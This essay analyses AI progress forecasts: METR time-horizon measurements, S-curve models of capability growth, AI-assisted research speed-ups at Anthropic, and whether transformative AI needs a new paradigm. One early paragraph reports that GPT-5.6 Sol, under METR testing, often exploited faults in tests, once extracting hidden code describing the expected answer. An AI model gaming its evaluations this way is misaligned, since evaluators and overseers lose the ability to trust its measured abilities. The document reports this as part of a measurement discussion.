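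The measurements are too poor to show whether the rate of AI progress has lastingly changed, and in November Kinniment and colleagues warned that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier suite take people 16 hours or more. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. Timothy Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be real or a statistical artefact.

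Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests, in one case extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The first is below Cotra's 20th percentile, and the other two are above the 80th.

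Cotra also suggests that the time horizon may soon stop being a useful measure of difficulty. A person debugging one program has to keep the whole problem in mind, but a year-long software project is usually a collection of smaller tasks that different people can do. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by dividing them among copies of itself. Its horizon, measured by the time one person would need, would then rise sharply without a comparable increase in ability. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a project well can take months. If it works even partly, a future bend in METR's chart will be harder to interpret than the one in 2024.

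### Faster progress from AI's own help

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and had interviewed about 15 of its staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

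METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the current acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very rough estimate that AI's help with research accounted for 80% of it. On this estimate, if progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, AI's help would supply 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would be 1.2 units a year.

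Anthropic's staff mostly use AI as an assistant and still direct the research themselves. In informal polls, those with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress. A 12-fold gain in individual productivity is compatible with a much smaller gain in overall progress. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the work takes 54% as long and progress is 1.8 times as fast.

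If METR is right, the rate of progress has changed without a new paradigm. Researchers may be getting more work done with the same methods. Unlike a one-off gain from a new training stage, this acceleration could compound, because better models would help to build their successors sooner. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

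There are other explanations. METR noted that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. It also thought that causes other than AI's help probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of these inputs, training computation.

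Outsiders cannot yet see a second break in ECI. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives the leading model of autumn 2026 a score of 166. This is 12 points above the best score of November 2025, about what the rate of 15 points a year since 2024 would predict. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says that Anthropic's released models alone could be read as a single jump, at Mythos, with no change in slope afterwards. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, make a lasting break more plausible. Anthropic could therefore see the evidence months before anyone outside. But according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated how fast progress was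 accelerating.

Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. An outsider would need those details to judge whether Anthropic has found an important new method. The public evidence is consistent with a break that came from AI's help alone, but it can't rule out a change of method that Anthropic has kept secret.

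## Growth as a succession of S-curves

A steady trend can come from a series of separate technologies, each of which improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all. If AI progress works this way, it will continue only as long as researchers find new methods before the old ones stop improving. In early 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used this idea to argue that a plateau might be close.

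### Old curves and new ones

The management consultant Richard Foster popularised the idea in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort put into improving it, and usually found an S-curve. Engineers learn slowly at first, then make rapid gains, then approach a limit where further effort achieves little. By then a rival technology with a higher limit may be on its own S-curve. Overall performance keeps growing if the new curve becomes steep before the old one levels off.

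Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the airspeed record as an example of growth through successive S-curves. Three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets, each improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record grew by about 4% a year from 1939 to 1976, when it reached about 3,500 km/h. It has stood since then because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engine. If it had kept growing at the same rate, it would now be around 28,000 km/h, the speed of a satellite in low orbit.

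Foster plotted progress against effort, but forecasters usually plot it against time. The difference matters for AI, where spending has grown very fast. A curve plotted against time can level off because spending stops growing, even if the technology is far from its limit.

### Why the start of an S-curve looks exponential

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

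Here y is performance at time t, L is the ceiling and r is the early growth rate. At the inflection point, t₀, performance is half the ceiling and is rising fastest. Long before t₀ the exponential term is much larger than 1, so y is almost equal to L·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is ordinary exponential growth. If E stands for this exponential, the S-curve is exactly

y = E / (1 + E/L)

The table compares an exponential trend in METR's time horizon with two S-curves that start out the same way.

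| Exponential trend | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1.00 hours |
| 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9.99 hours |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 99 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 91 hours | 909 hours |

METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by a factor of two either way, so nobody could tell these curves apart at ten hours. Early data also don't determine an S-curve's ceiling, because doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. METR doesn't fit S-curves to time horizons partly because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

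It is safer to work out the ceiling from what causes the growth. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. A good engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet, as Alexander points out, but nobody can calculate such a limit for AI.

A lengthening doubling time is the best warning in the data that growth is nearing a ceiling. On an S-curve with ceiling L and early growth rate r, performance y grows at a rate of r(1 − y/L). The rate is therefore 10% below its early value when performance reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% below at the inflection point, when performance reaches half the ceiling. Moving from the first point to the second takes 3.2 of the original doubling times, or about 14 months if the horizon had been doubling every 131 days. Analysts needed more than a year to establish that AI progress had sped up in 2024, so they might not confirm a slowdown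 until around the inflection point, when the horizon would be only one doubling below its ceiling.

### Base ability times reasoning

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) first fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas an earlier fit by Kwa and colleagues, using older data, had put it far in the future.

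Their main model splits ability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

B is base ability, which comes from pretraining and other training that does not target reasoning. R is the quality of the reasoning training. Both follow S-curves over time, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Without reasoning training, R is zero and the horizon is γ₁·B. If γ₂·R is 4, reasoning makes the horizon five times as long. Ge and colleagues multiply the base and reasoning terms because reasoning makes a good base model much more useful but is of little use without one.

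They estimate that base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, adding data and computation produced the early growth, until the cost became prohibitive. Reasoning then took over just as base ability was levelling off, which made two curves look like one exponential. The model stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then levels off unless researchers find another breakthrough about as important as reasoning.

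Ge and colleagues say they do not mean this as a rigorous forecast, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too. They aim to show that the evidence for such growth is fragile. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, *Position*, keeps that disclaimer but replaces the question in the title with a statement that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

### Why a fixed set of components slows down

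To show how several S-curves combine, Ge and colleagues also study a simplified model with k components, whose inflections are α units of time apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function with a ceiling of 1. The growth rate of f is the slope of its logarithm, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For one component, log σ(u) = −log(1 + e^(−u)), and the slope of this is e^(−u) / (1 + e^(−u)), which equals 1 − σ(u). Adding up the components gives

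growth rate = Σ (1 − σ(x − iα)), for i from 1 to k

Each component adds nearly 1 to the growth rate long before its inflection, a half at the inflection, and almost nothing long afterwards. The total therefore falls from k towards zero and never rises. With three components spaced four units apart, the numbers are:

| Time x | From component 1 | From component 2 | From component 3 | Growth rate | Growth over the next 4 units |
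|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.98 | 81,000-fold |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 2,900-fold |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 56-fold |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2-fold |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.02-fold |

Growth slows steadily in the middle stretch, although Ge and colleagues call it "squared exponential growth", which sounds like acceleration. They approximate this stretch as exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), where the minus sign makes the growth rate k − x/α, which falls as x increases.

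On a logarithmic chart this curve bends downwards throughout, whereas METR's data bend upwards because doubling times have shortened since 2024. The simplified model cannot reproduce the upward bend because every component in it grows at full speed from the start, including those not yet invented. The model with base ability and reasoning can reproduce it, because the 1 in (1 + γ₂·R) means that reasoning adds almost nothing until γ₂·R is a sizeable fraction of 1. Reasoning then speeds up growth for a while before it saturates, so the upward bend is compatible with a later plateau.

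For exponential growth to last, researchers must keep adding components. If they add a new one whenever an old one saturates, so that about three are always growing, the growth rate stays near 3 and the logarithmic chart shows a nearly straight line. The components are visible only if they overlap little. When each one levels off before the next starts growing quickly, the chart looks like a staircase.

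A smooth trend is not evidence that methods have stayed the same. METR's original trend line fits very well (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), even though it covers GPT-2, chatbots trained on human feedback, and the first reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the apparently steady gain in training efficiency came from the transformer and one other change. Reasoning models were a partial exception because they changed the trend's slope.

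### How well the S-curves fit

Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error, the average of (fitted horizon − measured horizon)². The square root of this error is a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit tried to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Horizons |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Success on each task |
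| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Logarithms of horizons |
| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes | Success on each task |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Success on each task |

The researchers calculated these errors on the same 15 models they used to fit the curves, so the errors do not test any prediction. The single S-curve also has three adjustable parameters, compared with two for the exponential and six for the main model.

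A bigger problem is that the measure of error uses raw horizons, so the newest models, which have by far the longest ones, dominate the result. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) adds ten times as much to the total error as missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon entirely. The years of exponential growth before 2024 therefore have little effect on the result. The measure also favours the single S-curve, the only one of the five that the researchers fitted to raw horizons.

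The comparison in the table provides little evidence about the shape of progress. The model made of two exponentials includes the ordinary exponential as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing. If both models had been fitted to minimise this error, the larger one would have done at least as well as the simple one, but its error is eight times as large. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, but they still treat the low error of the S-curves as support for a plateau.

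The inflection in base ability is also poorly supported. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model on their list that came out after o1-preview and clearly lacks reasoning training. The estimated inflection falls a month after its release. From then on, little in the data could distinguish a better base model from better reasoning, so the date depends heavily on assuming that both follow S-curves.

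### The ceiling and the models that passed it

The single S-curve implies a ceiling that later models can test. Ge and colleagues do not state the ceiling, but it must be twice the curve's value at the inflection on 6 June 2025. METR measured o3, from April, at 94 minutes and Grok 4, from July, at 109. Since the curve usually differs from the measurements by only about five minutes, it must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at around 200 minutes.

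A model had probably passed this ceiling before Ge and colleagues posted their preprint on 4 February 2026. On 19 December 2025, METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which is not in the preprint's data. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. METR added GPT-5.2 the day the preprint appeared. Lee puts the horizon of GPT-5.2 at 6 hours and that of the next leader, Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours.

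METR's enlarged task suite had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the single S-curve's ceiling by the same proportion puts it at just over five hours, slightly below the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which starts at 5.3 hours according to Planned Obsolescence. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was estimated at about 17 hours in April, and even the low end of that estimate, 8.5 hours, is well above the adjusted ceiling, so the single S-curve had failed within about three months.

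The model with base ability and reasoning is harder to reject. Until July 2026 it follows METR's long-run exponential, which would put the horizon at a little under five hours in April and about six in early June. Measured horizons were well above this, but the ordinary exponential was too low by the same amount. The model also implies that the horizon can never exceed roughly 23 hours, four times its June 2026 value. In that month reasoning is at half its limit and base ability is past half of its own, so each factor in the product can at most double.

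METR's published measurements cannot rule out that ceiling, because the task suite was unreliable above 16 hours. But the ceiling looks doubtful, because in November, five months after the predicted inflection in reasoning, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that time horizons follow S-curves. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who showed that shrinking gains in accuracy on single steps can add up to exponential growth in the length of task a model can finish. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and one error ruins the result. The chance of success is pⁿ, so the agent has even odds when

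n = log 0.5 / log p

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps with a 50% chance of making no errors. At 99.9% accuracy this horizon is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931. If accuracy follows an S-curve towards 100%, the horizon keeps growing exponentially even when the accuracy curve looks almost flat. The horizon has a ceiling only if accuracy levels off below 100%, which could happen, but the data on time horizons do not show at what level.

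### Whether breakthroughs are part of the trend

Although one predicted ceiling has failed, the broader point made by Ge and colleagues still stands: a smooth trend may depend on breakthroughs that are not guaranteed. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that includes GPT-5.2, still finds that four curves fit the data equally well, including one that levels off. Their forecasts differ by years. If ability rises in a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, the horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If ability rises at an increasing rate, the horizon reaches that length between mid-2028 and early 2032.

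The case for a slowdown is stronger when it identifies a cause, such as the limit on how long developers can keep raising reinforcement learning's share of computation. *METR Time Horizons* makes this argument, but it forecasts that growth will slow from its recent pace of about tenfold a year, not stop. Similarly, in the simplified model, losing one of three growing components cuts the growth rate by a third. Growth stops completely only if every component saturates and none is replaced.

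Alexander objects to the timing of the predicted plateau, and puts the paper by Ge and colleagues first in a list of forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasts predicted the same for the growth of solar power year after year. All such trends must flatten eventually, but that is no reason to expect them to flatten just when someone makes a forecast.

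The list includes only failures, and someone could make a similar list of forecasts that extended an exponential too far, such as those for airspeed. A better reply is that new paradigms have been arriving throughout the trend, so extending it already allows for more of them. Ge and colleagues anticipate this reply and agree that such extrapolation makes sense, since breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but they say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough as important as reasoning is coming.

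For people who lack such knowledge, Alexander suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long as it already has. He dates the current one from 2019, which gives a median of seven more years. Under the simplest version of this rule, a trend that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting another s years, so the chance of this one ending within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. But Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If the speed-up in 2024 counts as a change, the trend is only about two years old and the chance is 50%.

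The disagreement is about why breakthroughs have kept arriving. If research produces them fairly regularly, as it did improvements in chipmaking for decades, then more researchers and more computation should keep them coming, and AI's help with research might speed them up. If AI has instead had a few lucky finds, chance explains much of the straight line. The time-horizon data cover only about seven years and one clear breakthrough, reasoning models, which is far too little to tell which explanation is right.

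## Whether transformative AI needs a new paradigm, and how suddenly one would take effect

A shortage of breakthroughs would delay transformative AI only if current methods cannot produce it. Sarma and colleagues sort expert opinion on this question into three groups.

- Scaling maximalists expect AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, from more computation and from AI's help with research. They regard new algorithms as useful but incidental.
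- Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling it isn't enough. Some expect targeted improvements to close the gap and put AGI in the 2030s or 2040s. Others expect a more radical departure, perhaps not until the 2050s or later.
- Economic sceptics may hold any view about the technology itself. They expect it to transform the economy slowly, in the 2040s or later.

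Language models drafted most of that review, and people then checked and revised it. Its descriptions of individuals are mostly accurate. It treats Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a scaling maximalist. This is consistent with Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), which reports that in February he restated a hypothesis from 2017 that clever new methods matter much less than computation, data and length of training. The review describes Yann LeCun's opinions correctly but still places him at Meta. He left in November 2025 and founded the start-up AMI, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

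A bigger flaw is that the grouping places more radical changes at later dates. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a more radical change than LeCun does. Yet in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) he guesses that this change is probably 5 to 25 years away, and that it will take effect very fast once it comes.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the third position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He argues that firms have been slow to adopt AI because it lacks abilities they need, and that people who blame the usual slow spread of technology are making excuses for it. If he is right, some of the economic sceptics' evidence is really evidence that present methods are missing something.

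The most quoted survey of opinion comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which published it in March 2025 with its report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. There were 475 respondents, most of them academics. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but these people chose to take part, so the real uncertainty is larger.

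It is also hard to know which methods the survey's respondents were rejecting. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model only six months before the survey appeared, and respondents may have differed on whether reinforcement learning on top of a language model counted as a current approach. Doubt about scaling also doesn't imply a late date, since a respondent could expect the missing method within a few years.

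### What present systems lack

The argument for a new paradigm has three premises: present AI lacks some ability, more scaling and reinforcement learning will not supply it, and AI cannot be transformative without it. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only 34%. Advocates focus mostly on the first premise.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, says AI models lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills after training. Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, and Sutskever agreed on Patel's podcast some months later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns on the job has to fit into notes or its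 context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

Byrnes gives a more demanding version in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* (2026). He points out that people invented language, science and a world economy with no outside help, each generation building on concepts that earlier ones had made. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years without new data, would do anything similar. They might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doesn't think they could explore it for months and then build further concepts on it with all of this held only in their context windows. He sees the same ability in ordinary work, as when someone who often packs groceries develops a feel for what goes where.

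In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). He proposes a "world model", a system that predicts how its surroundings will change if it takes a given action, so that it can choose a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, reports one of his examples. When users said that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk there, many language models recommended walking, although the car had to get there too. Developers can easily train a model to get one such question right, but LeCun argues that a model without an internal simulation of the world will keep failing on others like it.

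Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks need help from explicit rules. His best recent evidence is an experiment at Tufts University, which he describes in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Researchers tested robot-control systems on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack piece by piece under strict rules. With three blocks, a system that combined a neural network with a rule-based planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best model that went straight from images and words to actions. With four blocks, a version new to the systems, the combined system succeeded 78% of the time and the others failed completely. However, the puzzle suits a planner unusually well because it has exact rules, which a task such as folding laundry lacks.

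### What the mathematical proofs change

Until recently, some critics held a broader version of the first premise, that language models can only repeat what people already know. The Indian Express' *When machines do math*, which a mathematician wrote in the summer of 2026, admits that this assumption now looks wrong. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* recounts that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, in October. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. According to Inc. Russia,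 the proof's first version had more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

These results refute the broad version of the premise and weaken LeCun's claim about planning. He says that a language model reasoning step by step only compares which text sounds more like a good plan. But sounding good is not enough for a proof to pass a computer's check. The systems that produce such proofs must be able to organise very long chains of dependent steps, at least where a computer can reject the bad ones.

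The proofs provide almost no evidence about physical cause and effect. In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun says the models excel at coding and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world. But a proof that mathematicians failed to find for 167 years doesn't seem predictable. The more important difference may be that a computer can easily check whether a proof is right, but usually can't easily check whether a household chore was done right.

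Continual learning also remains an open question, because a model can solve a problem that someone else posed without retaining anything it learned for the next one. In February, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that correct solutions to open mathematical problems do not establish general intelligence, which they define as flexible competence across many environments and unfamiliar tasks. By that definition, success in a single field could not establish it. But a critic who discounts each field in turn ought to say in advance which achievements would count.

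### Whether more training could supply the missing ability

The second premise is harder to support because it concerns models that nobody has built yet. One argument for it is that data will run out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. This would limit pretraining, but reinforcement learning generates much of its own data.

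LeCun says common additions, such as letting a model search documents or use tools, give it abilities from outside without changing how it learns. Byrnes states in *Foom & Doom 1* that language models will never scale to superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He says he won't argue for this claim there.

He gives a partial reason. He thinks the models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but gives them no clear way to go further. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a direct counterexample, since no human text contained a proof. Reinforcement learning can take models beyond existing human knowledge by rewarding whatever works, including things no person has written.

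Byrnes is more persuasive about cases where nothing can do the checking. Suppose a model produces text with probabilities p, and its developers train it on unlimited samples of that text. Training looks for the probabilities q that minimise the prediction error

−Σ p log q

and this is smallest when q equals p. The model is already the best possible predictor of its own output, so it learns nothing. Developers therefore have to select the better outputs before training on them. In mathematics a proof checker can do that. In most work the model itself might have to judge, and Byrnes expects that it would sometimes choose wrongly, absorb the mistake, and make further mistakes because of it.

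Commenters on the interview disagreed. One pointed out that developers could test a model's conclusions through experiments and human review, which are slower than a proof checker but serve the same purpose. Another argued that civilisation doesn't depend on any individual learning forever, because each generation trains the next. A million copies of one model could each work for a week, and their combined 19,000 or so years of experience could go into training its successor a month later. Both ideas could work in principle, but nobody knows how much checking ordinary jobs would require.

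The lack of continual learning might also slow progress without stopping it. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that without a breakthrough, models will acquire deep skills only when companies release new models, every few weeks or months. A system that learned while it worked could learn as fast as it produces text, around a hundred times human speed. Transformer reports that Amodei has suggested continual learning is easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Douglas's prediction has a date, but people could disagree about whether a solution is "satisfying".

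Marcus thinks companies have already accepted the second premise without admitting it. In a November 2026 interview described by Infobae, he said that since late 2023 they have surrounded their models with conventional programming while telling the public that they simply make the models larger. In March, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, which had over 500,000 lines and did not include the model itself. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program carries it out.

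Counting lines of code is a poor way to judge how much each part of an AI system contributes to its abilities, because a model's knowledge is in its parameters. The surrounding code manages permissions, tools and memory, whereas the rules in an expert system contained the expertise itself. But if Marcus is right that this combination is the hybrid AI he has long proposed, then companies have been using the new paradigm for about three years, and the need for it is no reason to expect transformative AI to be delayed.

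### Whether AI could be transformative without it

Even advocates of a new paradigm are unsure of the third premise. When the interviewer suggested that language models might be able to take over the world without the ability they lack, Byrnes replied that he had no strong opinion, though he leaned against the idea. LeCun says that the models will become more useful in many applications but will not reach human-level intelligence. That would rule out AGI on some definitions, but transformative AI is defined by its effects, and a technology can have transformative effects without a world model, as the steam engine did.

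R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds the opposite view. He expects AI within a couple of years that can do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though still with uneven abilities. Whether that would be transformative depends partly on how much of the economy relies on physical work. Inc. Russia points out that in physics, chemistry and biology, AI cannot shorten the experiments themselves, and scientists have more and more results to check and interpret. The third premise is therefore most plausible for physical work.

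It is least plausible for AI research, much of which consists of programming, mathematics and experiments on computers. If present methods speed up that research enough, they could help to find whatever is missing. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which this is impossible because language models cannot make the conceptual leaps that a new paradigm needs. Byrnes is less pessimistic and expects language models to help the way any good research software does. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

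The recent proofs weaken the claim that language models can't make conceptual leaps, but people had already stated the problems precisely, and nobody can state "find the next paradigm" in Lean. Researchers can still test a proposed learning algorithm by training a system with it and seeing what the system can do, so finding a new paradigm lies somewhere between proving a theorem and founding a science.

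According to 鉅亨網, LeCun predicted in an interview that by early 2027 the need for a paradigm shift would be obvious to everyone, but that there might be no solution yet. By the end of November 2026 the prediction looked likely to fail. After that month's scientific results, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. AGI in the strict sense, which includes learning any job as a person would, may still need a new method, but the case that transformative AI needs one is weaker.

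### How suddenly a new paradigm would take effect

If a new paradigm does turn out to be necessary, Byrnes and Scott Alexander disagree about what will happen when researchers find it.

Byrnes argues that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm still to discover. He reasons that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, repeats roughly the same circuit about 100 million times, that the human genome is small, and that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets without modification. Once a system based on this algorithm does anything clearly relevant to AGI, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and no more than about two calendar years. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the research needed for the same step at millions of person-years.

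He expects so little warning because the new system would have to be very good before anyone noticed it. Language models can already do a great deal, so a rival would attract little attention or money until it could do things they can't. It also couldn't reach the human level quickly by imitating text. It would have to work its way up from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, and Byrnes thinks that a system able to climb to the human level could climb past it with little more than extra training. He borrows a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

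rate of improvement = research effort / difficulty of improving AI

Others who expect a sudden take-off usually think that progress is difficult but that AI will multiply the effort put into it. Byrnes thinks progress will be easy, so it would be fast even if AI contributed nothing.

With so much money at stake, perhaps somebody should have found such an algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he compared the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a $1 million prize and which might still turn out to be short. The comparison now looks weaker, because the first proof was enormous and a language model helped to find it. A short argument may yet emerge, since Lean proofs spell out far more than human ones.

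Critics also expect early versions of a new method to work poorly and improve gradually. Byrnes replies that gradual improvement would require a bottleneck that permits impressive results but still prevents superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. That is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when nobody has discovered the algorithm.

Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten is much less dramatic. He argues that past paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after an old method stopped turning computation into results. If language models stall, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try alternatives they already have, after which growth resumes from where it stopped, at the same rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but in his view developers spent most of that time scaling up, which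 they would not have to do again.

Both forecasts rely on existing computing power. Alexander assumes that companies will give the new method their large data centres. Byrnes guesses that something like one gaming graphics card could run, and even train, a human-level AI at human speed. To fit twenty years of learning at that speed into the couple of weeks he expects, developers would need about 520 such cards working perfectly in parallel, which a small company could afford. A commenter on his post objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, these would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. But a connection in the brain may not correspond to a parameter in a computer.

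The size of any jump depends on who is right about this. If a new method needs f times less computation for the same result, and training computation normally grows g-fold a year, switching to it is worth

years gained = log f / log g

If training computation grows fivefold a year, a tenfold improvement in efficiency is equivalent to 1.4 years of growth, and a thousandfold improvement to 4.3 years. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. If training computation has kept growing four- to sixfold a year since then, today's largest training runs are eight or nine years of growth beyond what the new AI would need. In that case, progress could hardly resume at its old pace. Alexander's forecast therefore requires a new method that is only modestly more efficient, or one that needs a lot of refinement first.

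The forecasts also differ on how compatible the new method will be with present ones. Alexander expects it to stay within deep learning. LeCun would keep language models to handle language within a larger system, and Marcus would add rules to neural networks. Companies could add such parts gradually, so the trend might hardly break. Byrnes expects a very different learning algorithm, to which the scaling curves of language models would not apply, but like Alexander he assumes that it will run on graphics cards. If the new method needed new kinds of chips, both forecasts would be too fast, because manufacturers would first have to design and build those chips.

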